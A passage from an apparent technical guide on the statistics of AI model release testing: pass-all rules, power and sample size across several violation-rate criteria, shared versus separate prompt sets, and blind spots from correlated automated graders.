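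In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues' hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The usual 95% interval for coding would be almost the same, at about 44% to 50%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the usual standard errors were much narrower than their model's intervals, but a standard error is only about half the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval. Their model grouped questions only by domain in this example, so it made no allowance for related questions within a domain. The overall score differed more. A simple average of all the questions gives 78%, because most are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model gives the two domains equal weight.

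The method made more difference with repeated runs. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts at each task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, the models solved some tasks every time and others never, and a beta-binomial model fitted the results better than a binomial one. A follow-up paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters.

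Hierarchical models can also narrow the intervals. Keller and colleagues applied a non-Bayesian version to 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary shows intervals for one of these benchmarks, and the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than the usual ones. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions about how question difficulty varies.

For criterion C, the result would depend mostly on those assumptions. A Bayesian model needs a prior, a distribution giving the probability of each failure rate before the test. With no severe violations in the data, the prior largely determines the model's estimate of how much templates differ, and therefore how far it discounts the 3,000 prompts. The prior in the coding and reasoning example is centred on an accuracy of 50%, and a failure rate of 0.1% would be about six standard deviations away. That prior is harmless for a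 benchmark with thousands of right and wrong answers, but it would be a poor choice for severe violations. A team using a hierarchical model for C should base its prior on results from earlier models, fix it before the test, and check whether the candidate still passes under less favourable priors.

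## Sizing the dataset when every criterion must pass

The team's candidate has to pass all of A, B and C. A good candidate could be wrongly rejected on any of the three, so the dataset has to be large enough to allow for that. Requiring all three passes does not increase the chance of releasing a bad candidate. The calculations in this section again assume independent prompts and, except where stated, perfect grading.

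### Why the significance level needs no correction

Suppose the candidate violates at least one criterion, and call one of the violated criteria V. The team releases the candidate only if it passes every test, including the test for V. So

P(release) = P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the test for V) ≤ α

This holds whichever criterion V is and however the tests are related.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for a buyer deciding whether to accept a product. The example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer can test each property separately at level α, without a realistic joint model of all nine, which would be very hard to build. Berger also showed that the error rate reaches α under mild conditions. The worst case is a fabric that just misses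 one standard and is excellent on all the others.

The team does need a correction if it would release an update that passes any one of the tests, whether for being faster, cheaper or more accurate than the current model. If the update is no better in any respect and the three tests are independent, each run at 5%, at least one will pass by luck 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time. Testing each at 5% / 3, or 1.67%, keeps this at 5% or less. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, applies the same calculation to clinical trials. With ten independent outcomes, each tested at 2.5%, an ineffective drug would appear to work on at least one of them about 22% of the time.

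Many decisions combine the two rules. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. At least one "success metric" must improve, and every "guardrail metric" must be shown not to have worsened by more than a set margin. The significance level is divided among the success metrics only. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, calculates that with two success metrics and ten guardrails, each success metric is tested at 2.5%, compared with 0.4% if the correction covered all twelve metrics.

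One of Schultzberg's reasons for not correcting the guardrails doesn't apply to safety criteria. Schultzberg counts a release as correct even if a guardrail passes by mistake, as long as the change truly improves a success metric. But a chatbot that violates criterion C should not be released, however much faster it is. The guardrails still need no correction, because the proof above shows that the chance of this error is also at most 5%.

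AI researchers use the pass-all rule too. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) accepts a new method for image generators as non-inferior only if it stays within the margin on each of two benchmarks, with no correction.

The proof covers only the release decision. Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that all the confidence bounds are correct at the same time. If the team publishes a 95% upper bound for each of its three criteria, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 15%. To claim 95% confidence in all three together, the team would have to publish a 98.3% bound for each.

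### The cost in power

Requiring every criterion to pass reduces joint power. FDA gives the example of a drug that must be shown to work on two outcomes. If the outcomes are independent and the trial has 80% power for each, its power for both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Raising the power for each to about 90% restores the joint power to about 80%, which takes about a third more patients by the usual normal formula. FDA advises trial designers to think carefully before requiring more than two such outcomes.

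The chance of passing every criterion falls quickly as criteria are added. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that a harmless change passes all ten guardrails less than 11% of the time when the guardrails are independent and each has 80% power.

They prove two lemmas about where the correction belongs. Let M be the number of tests and β the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a good candidate.

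- If passing any one test is enough, test each at significance level α/M and plan each for power 1 − β.
- If every test must pass, test each at significance level α and plan each for power 1 − β/M.

Schultzberg and colleagues then simulated Spotify's rule with five success metrics and five guardrails, 100,000 times in each setting. The rule also blocked a change if any metric got significantly worse or a data-quality check failed. The table shows how often the rule released a good change when the target was 80%.

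| Design | Independent metrics | Metrics with a correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.5% | 61.8% |
| Correction of the significance level only | 32.3% | 75.6% |
| Correction of power as well | 85.9% | 95.2% |

When five independent guardrails each had 80% power, all five passed only 33% of the time. Correcting the significance level did not help. The design that met the target gave each guardrail about 97% power, which takes roughly twice as much data as 80%. Because this design has to work whatever the correlation between metrics, it overshot the target by 15 percentage points when they were almost perfectly correlated.

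### The planning rule

The second lemma holds because a good candidate is rejected if it fails at least one test, and the probability of that is at most the sum of its probabilities of failing each test. The planning rule therefore requires the criteria's probabilities of false rejection to add up to no more than the total the team accepts, which is 20% for 80% joint power.

The rule also implies that the joint power of an existing dataset is at least 100% minus the sum of the criteria's false rejection probabilities. As before, the joint power is at most the power for the strictest criterion.

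When tested on 3,000 prompts, the candidate whose true rates are half of each limit almost never fails A, but it fails B about 8% of the time and C about 78% of the time. Its joint power is therefore between about 14% and 22%.

The team can calculate the joint power exactly because each response gets one severity grade. The candidate passes C only if there are no severe violations, which happens 22.3% of the time. In those cases, its chance of passing B is slightly higher, about 96.5%, because severe violations also count as serious. The joint power is therefore 22.3% × 96.5%, or 21.5%. It would be 20.5% if the tests were independent.

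In general, joint power is higher when the tests tend to pass and fail together. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a safe update on 32 slices, the release rate rose from 24% when the slices were independent to 63% when they shared half of their random variation, and to 96% when they shared all of it. The release rate for a harmful update stayed below 3% throughout. If a team can estimate the correlations, it can calculate the joint power directly. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* (McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for trials with a mixture of continuous, graded and yes/no outcomes. The planning rule is safer when the correlations are unknown, as they usually are for rare failures.

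For the hypothetical team, the correlations hardly matter. Even if A and B could never fail, the joint power on 3,000 prompts would be only 22.3%. Criterion C alone determines how large the dataset must be. With 19,439 prompts, the candidate passes C 82% of the time and almost never fails A or B, so the joint power is also 82%.

A dataset large enough for the strictest criterion can still be too small when every criterion must pass. In a four-outcome example based on a lupus trial, McMenamin and colleagues found that requiring all four outcomes took a larger sample than requiring the hardest one alone. This happens when other criteria are nearly as hard to pass as the strictest.

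### Why an equal division wastes data

Schultzberg and colleagues divide β equally among the tests, but their proof only needs the shares to add up to β. An equal division is sensible on a platform where thousands of experiments need one simple rule, but it requires a larger dataset than necessary when one criterion is much harder than the rest.

It is better to give C nearly the whole 20%, since A and B use almost none of it on a dataset large enough for C. If the team divided the 20% equally, each criterion would get 6.7% and need 93.3% power. A would reach that with fewer than 600 prompts and B with about 2,900, but C would need about 29,100. That is about 50% more than the 19,439 prompts that already give a joint power above 80%, and it would raise the joint power to about 93%, which is more than the team asked for.

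The division takes more thought when two criteria are hard. Suppose the team adds the earlier comparison with the previous model, in which the share of acceptable answers may not fall by a full percentage point. Suppose also that the models differ on 10% of prompts, that neither is truly better, and that the candidate's severe violation rate is a tenth of C's limit. Dividing the 20% allowance equally among the four criteria gives each a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the candidate, and the comparison then needs about 10,800 prompts. With about 6,800 prompts, the comparison wrongly rejects the candidate 16.8% of the time and C does so 3.2% of the time. The smaller dataset is enough because these add up to the 20% allowed.

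The team can find the smallest dataset by adding up the false rejection probabilities at several sizes and choosing the first size at which the total is low enough. It doesn't have to decide on the shares beforehand. It should also check the sizes just above the one it chooses, because exact power follows a sawtooth pattern.

### Other checks that can block a release

Any check that can block a good candidate uses up part of β, the total accepted risk of blocking one. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore reserve part of β for false alarms from their checks on deterioration and data quality.

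The earlier test of the grader, which has to catch all 59 known severe violations, is a check of this kind. A grader that truly catches 99% of severe violations passes it only 55% of the time, so the joint power of the whole procedure would be little more than half, however many prompts the team collected. With a larger check of 181 known violations and up to four misses allowed, the same grader passes 96% of the time, and a grader that catches only 95% still passes less than 5% of the time.

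A grader that passes its check may still miss up to 5% of severe violations, so the team has to test for a measured rate below 0.095% instead of 0.1%. This takes 24,400 prompts, about a quarter more than the 19,439 that would be enough with perfect grading, and allows 15 confirmed severe violations. A candidate at half the limit then fails C about 16% of the time, and the grader fails its own check about 4% of the time, which together just fit within the 20%.

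### The formula for many slices

Zhang and colleagues give a sample size formula for an update that must avoid an unacceptable loss on each of K slices, such as languages or groups of customers. Each slice needs

n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

Here γ is the gap between the update's true change in score and the largest loss allowed. W is the width of the range of possible changes on a single item, which is 2 if scores run from 0 to 1. The significance level α is not divided by K because the release decision needs no correction for multiple tests. The term K/β appears because β is divided equally among the K slices.

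The number of items needed per slice grows slowly with the number of slices, because that number appears inside a logarithm. With α at 5% and β at 20%, going from one slice to 32 raises the items needed per slice by about 76%, whereas halving the gap γ quadruples them. The total number of items still rises steeply if each slice needs its own. The hypothetical team avoids this increase because it tests all its criteria on the same responses.

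The formula guarantees enough data, but often far more than necessary, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores within the stated range and so allows for the worst case. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a safe update, the formula gives about 800 observations for one slice and 1,410 per slice for 32 slices. With the exact test from the same simulation, about 270 and 750 would be enough.

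Their experiment with real models shows how severe the shortage can be. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated each of the ten digits as a slice, with a permitted loss of three percentage points of accuracy. The release test had 360 images, or 35 to 37 per digit. They ran the experiment with five random seeds for each of two kinds of further training, one on only five of the digits and one on all ten. All ten proposed updates failed, including those proposed from the full training on all ten digits, which had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%.

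With 36 images, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is about 41 percentage points. To pass, an update would therefore have had to improve accuracy on every digit by about 38 points, which is impossible when the existing model already scores above 90%. Each digit would need about 6,660 images for an update with no observed change to pass. The formula gives about 30,600 images per digit for an update with no true change to have an 80% chance of passing on all ten.

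A better test would have reduced the shortage of images but not removed it. Suppose the team counts only the images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If there are none among 36, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 8%. Showing that the loss is below three points takes 99 images per digit with no such errors. That is far fewer than 6,660, but nearly three times what the researchers had.

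### The dispute over loosening the significance level

Some statisticians and economists think pass-all rules are too strict and want to recover the lost power by raising α for each test. FDA had already rejected this in its guidance, even for an increase from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07. A drug for a disease with two essential features has to be shown to work on both, and a looser test would weaken the evidence about each.

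Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, replied that the rule can hold the risk of a mistaken approval far below its intended level. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent outcomes, it passes both tests at 2.5% only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each at 15.8% would raise that risk to 2.5% and give much more power. They accept that each test should stay at 2.5% if the aim is to be sure of an effect on each outcome.

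Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, make a similar case for diseases with few patients. In their simulation of an ineffective drug with two outcomes correlated at 0.4, the drug passed a pass-all rule only 0.7% of the time, although the rule was meant to have a 5% error rate. For a drug that worked on both outcomes, the rule had 77% power, compared with 95% for a test of the average effect. They suggest testing the average effect or raising α.

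The hypothetical team's tests have the same property. A candidate at all three limits would pass A, B and C on 3,000 prompts about 0.1% of the time, far below the 5% the team accepts. If the tests were independent, the team could follow the critics' reasoning and test each criterion at the 36.8% significance level, the cube root of 5%. Criterion C would then need 999 clean responses instead of 2,995, and a candidate at half the limit would pass it 61% of the time instead of 22%.

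Now suppose the candidate exceeds only C's limit. Its rates are 1% for any violation, 0.3% for serious violations and just over 0.1% for severe ones. It passes A and B almost every time, so its chance of release is essentially its chance of passing C. That chance is 5% with the ordinary test on 2,995 prompts and 37% with the looser test on 999 prompts. If its severe violation rate were 0.2%, twice the limit, its chance of release would still be 14% with the looser test, compared with 0.25% with the ordinary test.

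The critics' calculations assume that the drug fails on every outcome. If it fails on only one, the pass-all rule can reach its full error rate without perfectly correlated outcomes, contrary to what Dickson and colleagues argue. When the drug in their own simulations worked on one outcome and had no effect on the other, the rule approved it 5% of the time, exactly the intended rate, although the correlation was 0.9. Berger identified this as the worst case.

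The average does worse in that case, with the drug approved in 41% of the simulated trials. That may be reasonable for a drug meant to slow a disease as a whole, and Dickson and colleagues are clear that the two methods are for answering different questions. For release criteria, an average lets good results on common, mild violations make up for bad results on severe ones. For example, a candidate with rates of 1%, 0.3% and 0.2% for A, B and C is at 0.2, 0.3 and 2 times the limits, which average 0.83. It would meet a limit of 1 on the average although its severe violation rate is twice what C allows, and more data would make it more likely to pass.

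Berger also shows that, under certain conditions, the pass-all rule has at least as much power as any other rule that has the same guarantee and never turns a pass into a fail when results improve. A looser test therefore gains power by accepting a higher risk of passing candidates that violate a single criterion.

The critics would have a stronger case if severe violations became too common only when milder ones did too, because a candidate that failed C would then nearly always fail A or B as well. But the team would need good evidence for this, since one jailbreak that reliably produces severe violations could raise their rate without much effect on the other two rates.

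The acceptable α also depends on what the release report claims. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, accepts that α may be raised for a claim about a whole set of tests, but treats a claim about one hypothesis as a separate inference with its own error rate. A developer will almost certainly want to state that its severe violation rate is below 0.1%, and a test at α = 36.8% would provide very little support for that statement.

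If the team decides that 5% is too strict for criterion C, it can choose 10% instead and state openly that a model at the limit has a 10% chance of passing. The minimum dataset size then falls to 2,302 prompts.

### What to fix in the analysis plan

FDA expects a trial's sponsor to specify all outcomes and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan after seeing which patients received the drug. Zhang and colleagues set out a similar procedure for model releases. The hypothetical team's plan should fix the following before anyone sees the candidate's responses to the release prompts:

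- **Candidate:** the exact model version, with its system prompt and any filters.
- **Criteria:** the limit for each, the unit it counts, the population of requests it covers, and whether it can block the release or is only reported.
- **Grading:** the severity definitions, the automated grader and its instructions, the human review, and the treatment of responses that nobody could grade.
- **Test:** the significance level, the number of prompts and the most failures allowed for each criterion. If prompts are related, the plan also needs the way they are grouped and the assumed correlation.
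- **Power:** the true rates used in the calculation, the accepted probability of false rejection, and every other check that counts towards it.
- **Outcome:** what the team will do if the candidate fails. Zhang and colleagues keep the existing model, end the attempt and record the failure.

Stating the rule as a count prevents later arguments. If the plan allows 15 confirmed severe violations in 24,400 responses, a candidate with 16 fails, and nobody can then debate whether one of them was severe.

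Dropping a criterion late is much more dangerous than adding one. If the team drops C after the candidate fails it, they will almost certainly release a candidate that violates only C. Adding a criterion can't raise the chance of a false release, because the candidate must still pass all the others. It can still make the team reject a good candidate, especially if someone chooses the criterion after seeing a result they dislike.

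The written criteria also have to be the ones people use to make the decision. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters often hesitate to make a metric a guardrail because it would require too large a sample. If they still consider that metric when they decide, they run the same risk of rejecting a good change but leave that risk out of their calculations. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its plan allowed 15 severe violations but its leaders would refuse to release a model with even one.

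## Choosing between one shared dataset and separate ones

The team could give each criterion its own prompts instead of testing all three on the same ones. Separate sets provide independent evidence, but on a fixed budget they leave less data for each criterion.

### The same 3,000 prompts, shared or split

The team can test every criterion on all 3,000 prompts or divide them equally, with 1,000 for each criterion. The table shows how often a candidate would pass if its true rate on each criterion were half the limit.

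| Design | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 shared prompts | over 99.9% | 92% | 22% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 prompts for each | 99.5% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Even a candidate with no failures on 1,000 prompts can't pass criterion C, so the equal split makes release impossible. An unequal split doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest sets on which the candidate could pass have 59, 299 and 2,995 prompts, or 3,353 in total. With sets of those sizes, the candidate would pass only if it had no failures in any of them, which would happen 1.1% of the time.

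With a larger budget, the benefit of sharing depends on how unequal the criteria's needs are. For 80% power on each criterion, the team needs 361, 1,941 and 19,439 prompts. Separate sets would take 21,741 prompts in total and a shared set would take 19,439, so sharing saves only about a tenth. But three independent tests with about 80% power each would all pass a good candidate only slightly more than half the time. Separate sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 19,439 prompts would raise that chance to about 81%, roughly the same as with the shared set. Sharing would then save 6,000 prompts.

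A shared dataset saves many more prompts when several criteria are equally strict. If the team had 0.1% limits on three kinds of severe violation (weapons, self-harm and fraud), it would need 58,317 prompts in total to reach 80% power on each with separate datasets, and 19,439 with a shared one.

### Writing, running and grading

A shared dataset saves work on writing prompts and running the model, but it saves work on grading only if a grader can assess every criterion in one reading of a response. The team's severity grade meets this condition. But criteria for medical accuracy and legal risk might need two different experts to read the same response.

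Grading can be the largest expense. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's set of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the main runs cost about $90 to generate projects and $44 to grade them, but a part of the experiment labelled "every grader" cost $261. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper on a shared repository of evaluation results, adds 60% to its cost estimates for an AI judge.

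Suppose the hypothetical team pays $3 to write a prompt and run the candidate on it, and $1 for each reading of a response. All four designs in the table have a joint power of about 81% or 82% for a candidate at half the limits.

| Design | Prompts | Readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 19,439 | 25,439 | 25,439 | $102,000 |
| Shared set, every response read three times | 19,439 | 58,317 | $117,000 |
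| Shared set, 1,000 responses read for A, 5,000 for B, all for C | 19,439 | 25,439 | $84,000 |
| Shared set, one severity grade for all three | 19,439 | 19,439 | $78,000 |

If each criterion needs its own reading, grading every response three times makes the shared set more expensive than separate ones. Most of the extra money goes to readings for criteria A and B, which already have ample data. The team can avoid this by reading only a random subset of responses for A and B, drawn before anyone sees the results. It then pays for as many readings as separate sets would need, but for fewer prompts.

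### When the tests err together

When several criteria share a sample, the same sampling error can affect all of them. If the sample happens to include unusually few risky requests, the candidate will probably look better than it is on both B and C. With separate samples, both would have to include unusually few risky requests for this to happen.

Dependence between tests makes both good and bad candidates more likely to pass all of them. The table shows how often a candidate would pass both of two tests, each with 80% power and a 5% significance level. At a correlation of 0 the tests are independent, and at 1 a candidate always passes both or fails both. The two cases in between assume normally distributed test results.

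| Correlation between the tests | Good candidate passes both | Candidate at both limits passes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% |

With a shared dataset, the chance of a false release still never exceeds 5%, because the proof for pass-all rules doesn't require independent tests. But the team loses the extra protection that separate datasets give against candidates that violate more than one criterion, since a single lucky sample can get them through. A candidate that violates only C needs just one lucky result in either design, so separate datasets give no extra protection against it.

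Using the same prompts doesn't by itself make two tests strongly dependent. In a study of data reuse, Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error*, prove that for a wide class of tests on large samples, the correlation is the product of two factors:

correlation between tests = [shared items / √(n₁ × n₂)] × correlation between outcomes on one item

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in the two tests. When the tests use exactly the same items, the factor in square brackets is 1, and the correlation depends only on how strongly the two outcomes are associated.

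Most serious violations aren't severe, so for a candidate at the limits of both B and C, the correlation between the two outcomes is only about √(0.1% / 1%), or 0.3. Such a candidate would pass both B and C about 0.5% of the time on 3,000 shared prompts, and about 0.2% of the time on two separate sets of 3,000. The team would have to double the number of prompts to get that reduction, and would probably do better to spend the money on a larger shared set.

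Results for some pairs of criteria are negatively correlated. For example, a response can't both refuse a request and comply with it harmfully, so a candidate is slightly less likely to pass both the refusal test and the harmful-compliance test than it would be if the tests were independent. In the worst case, two tests with 80% power each would both pass a good candidate only 60% of the time. The planning rule for joint power already allows for this.

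### The case against using all the data

Researchers who study shared medical databases have been more worried about reuse. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Gluttony*, examine the common practice of using every eligible record in every study. The argument they give for it is that a test's power generally rises with the amount of data, so a researcher who wants to miss as few real effects as possible should use all of it.

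One objection to reusing data is that false positives become more likely to occur together. A simulation compared seven treatments with a control group when no treatment had any effect. In one design, all seven comparisons used the same 100 control patients, and in the other, each had its own control group. Individual tests gave a false positive about 5.1% of the time in both designs. But three or more false positives occurred together in 2.9% of trials with the shared control group, compared with 0.4% with separate ones.

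Related outcomes can be much more dependent than that. In another simulation, Dale and colleagues compared the survival of two identical groups of patients after one year and after five. When the one-year test wrongly found a difference, the five-year test did too 85% of the time. A second finding that seems to confirm the first may therefore add very little evidence.

Dale and colleagues propose a remedy they call "data temperance", which is to use only as much data as each test needs. A researcher uses a power calculation to find the necessary sample size, then draws a random sample of that size from the database. Different researchers' samples may overlap, but usually not by much if the database is large. In their 2026 paper, Dale and colleagues recommend at least 99% power for each test, because using extra data from a large database has little downside.

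In a medical database, each study produces its own conclusion, and several wrong conclusions at once can mislead a whole field. The hypothetical team makes a single release decision from all its tests, so the effect of concentrated errors depends on the kind of error.

A single false rejection blocks the release of a good candidate, so it is better for false rejections to occur together. The shared control group produced no errors in 77% of trials, compared with 69% for the separate groups. If each error had been a false rejection, the shared design would have released more good candidates. Dale and colleagues observe more generally that the chance of at least one error is lowest when errors are most concentrated. They consider this a reason not to judge a research programme by that measure, but it is the right measure for a team whose good candidate must pass every test.

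A candidate that violates several criteria is released only if the tests for all of those criteria mistakenly pass it. All seven comparisons gave errors in six of the 10,000 trials with the shared control group and in none with separate ones. Concentrating errors in the same trials makes this kind of false release more likely, though its probability can't exceed the significance level.

If the team has already graded every response for severity, it would gain little by using less data. It would have to ignore serious violations it had already found, which would be hard to defend after an incident. Data temperance is more useful when each criterion needs a separate reading. In the cost example, the subsets of 1,000 responses for A and 5,000 for B each provide over 99% power, so using them follows Dale and colleagues' advice and avoids more than half of the readings.

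Both papers make an exception for rare outcomes, which are the closest parallel to criterion C. In one example with 50 patients per treatment and 100 controls, giving two treatments separate halves of the control group raised the share of missed effects from 18.2% to 30.3%. According to the later paper's theory, an equal split among three tests leaves each with a third of its efficiency. This understates the loss for C, which would have no power with only 1,000 of the 3,000 prompts.

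They also worry about researchers basing one study's hypothesis on the previous study's results. This concern doesn't apply as long as the team tests one fixed candidate against criteria it chose beforehand.

### Several tests of one requirement

Pollanen reports a much larger disadvantage of correlated release tests. In the main example, a developer has 1,000 flawed models and 10 good ones, and wants 99% of released models to be good. Each test passes a flawed model 30% of the time and a good model 95% of the time. The developer releases only models that pass every test.

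If the tests are independent, eight are enough. A flawed model passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.0066%, so the developer can expect to release 0.07 flawed models. A good model passes all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the developer can expect to release 6.6 good models. About 99% of released models would therefore be good, compared with 97% after seven tests.

Pollanen then introduces correlation by giving each model a hidden factor that affects all its results. The model's score on each test is

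score = √ρ × hidden factor + √(1 − ρ) × random noise

and the model passes if its score is above a threshold. For a flawed model, the hidden factor represents how well the flaw escapes the tests. The correlation ρ determines how much this matters compared with the noise specific to each test. When ρ is high, a flawed model that has passed several tests will probably pass the next one too, so each additional test removes fewer flawed models.

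| Correlation (ρ) | Tests needed for 99% | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | under 10% |

Underestimating the correlation can also lead a team to release more flawed versions than it expects. In another example, a team applies 12 tests to 500 versions of a model, of which 10 are good. If it assumes a correlation of 0.2, it expects to release 0.4 flawed versions. If the true correlation is 0.4, the expected number is 4.3.

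This doesn't mean that the hypothetical team would need thousands of tests just because it uses the same prompts for A, B and C. Pollanen's tests are all noisy measures of one requirement, so failing one of them is only weak evidence of a flaw. The team's criteria are separate mandatory requirements. A candidate can meet A while violating C, and more tests of A wouldn't reveal that, even if they were independent. Pollanen's 99% target is also for the share of released models that are good, which depends on how many flawed models the developer starts with. The team's 5% is the highest chance that a bad candidate passes, however many bad candidates there are.

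Pollanen's warning does apply when a team uses several tests for a single criterion. If the team grades the same responses for severe violations with three similar graders, or tests three similar sets of prompts, three clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

Chance errors shrink as the dataset grows. A candidate that exceeds C's limit might, by chance, produce no severe violations on 3,000 prompts, but this is much less likely on 19,439. More data of the same kind does not remove blind spots, which are kinds of failure that the prompts never provoke or the grader never detects.

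Suppose a tenth of real requests come in long conversations, but the dataset contains only short ones. The candidate commits a severe violation in 2% of responses in long conversations and 0.005% of other responses. Its overall rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. On 3,000 short prompts it would pass criterion C 86% of the time, and on 19,439 it would pass almost every time. Adding more short prompts would therefore make a false release more likely, because the test would more precisely measure the rate in short conversations instead of the overall rate.

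Separate datasets wouldn't help if the team built them all from short prompts. But a sample of only 149 responses from long conversations would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe violation.

The grader may also miss a type of severe violation entirely, in which case responses containing it count towards none of A, B and C. Three separate datasets would have the same error if they used the same grader.

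A team can allow for a known, stable rate of missed violations by collecting more data. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that the sample needed to estimate how common a flaw is rises from 147 to 292 when the grader catches 50% of cases instead of 95%. But if a grader misses one type of violation completely, its overall sensitivity changes with the candidate. It might catch 90% of the previous model's violations and almost none of the next one's.

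Grading each response several times doesn't remove the problem either, because averaging reduces only the part of a grader's error that varies between runs (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). One grader in that study, which accepted only exact matches, rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors were in the same direction.

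Adding more AI graders helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 human answers to each question as the standard. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the design effect formula, nine graders with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

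Choosing graders from different developers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, however, models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than others, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Different types of automated grader can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised "decision model".

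High agreement with human grades can also hide a systematic error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated yes/no grades with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 against human grades, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". Tests on the uncorrected grades still gave false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

Combining graders works better when they make different mistakes. Ghafouri compared a majority vote of six language models with the benchmark's grader and a separate rule-based checker. The table shows the share of inserted errors that each caught.

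| Inserted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong clinical code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 91% | 71% | 87% |

Together, the three methods caught every inserted error, although each alone missed many. The rule-based checker had the lowest overall score, but it caught every skipped check that the benchmark's grader missed. A team choosing a second grader should therefore look at which errors it catches that the first misses, since overall accuracy may be a poor guide.

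### Which design to use

A shared dataset is the better choice when all the criteria concern the same population of requests and a random sample of those requests can be used to test each one. The hypothetical team is in this situation. One severity grade serves all three criteria, and criterion C needs nearly every prompt the team can afford. The case is less clear when each criterion needs its own expensive reading, but sharing is usually still cheaper if the easier criteria are tested on random subsets.

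Criteria that cover different populations need separate datasets. Suppose the team adds a limit on how often the candidate refuses legitimate medical questions, and another on how often deliberate attacks succeed. A random sample of user requests would contain few such questions or attacks, and the team would have to exclude any added attacks from the analysis for criterion C.

Separate datasets also make sense when someone wants independent confirmation, such as an outside evaluator who doubts the developer's results. To find problems that the developer's method misses, the evaluator has to choose prompts and grade responses differently. A fresh sample from the same source with the same grader protects only against chance errors, and a larger shared dataset often does that with less work.

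A shared core with a dedicated supplement suits a team that has one criterion much stricter than the others, or a known gap in its prompts. The hypothetical team could grade 5,000 prompts for all three criteria and another 14,439 only for severe violations. The tests of B and C would have about half the correlation they have on a fully shared set, and C would still have 82% power. If the supplement is a random sample of the same traffic as the core, the team can add the two counts of severe violations. If it concentrates on long conversations or risky requests, the team has to weight the results to match real traffic. In both cases, the analysis plan should state which criteria the supplement counts towards, so that nobody can add its results to B only when they help the candidate pass.

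## What to do when the strictest criterion lacks data

The team has 3,000 prompts, but criterion C needs 19,439 for an 80% chance of passing a candidate whose severe violation rate is half the limit. The team should first consider collecting more prompts, choosing them more efficiently and testing in stages, because these options keep both the criterion and the 5% limit on false releases. The other remedies replace data with assumptions or weaken the criterion.

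### More prompts for criterion C alone

The simplest remedy is to collect another 16,439 prompts and grade the responses only for severe violations, since A and B already have enough data. At the earlier prices of $3 to write and run a prompt and $1 to read a response, this costs about $66,000. This approach needs no new assumption, as long as the extra prompts come from the same traffic.

The team has to settle the number of test prompts before it sees any results. Suppose it tests 3,000 prompts, releases the candidate if there are no severe violations, and otherwise extends the test to 19,439 prompts and allows up to 12 violations. Either rule alone would pass a model whose true violation rate is at the limit no more than 5% of the time. Using both gives that model two chances to pass, which raises the rate to about 9%.

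### Oversampling risky requests

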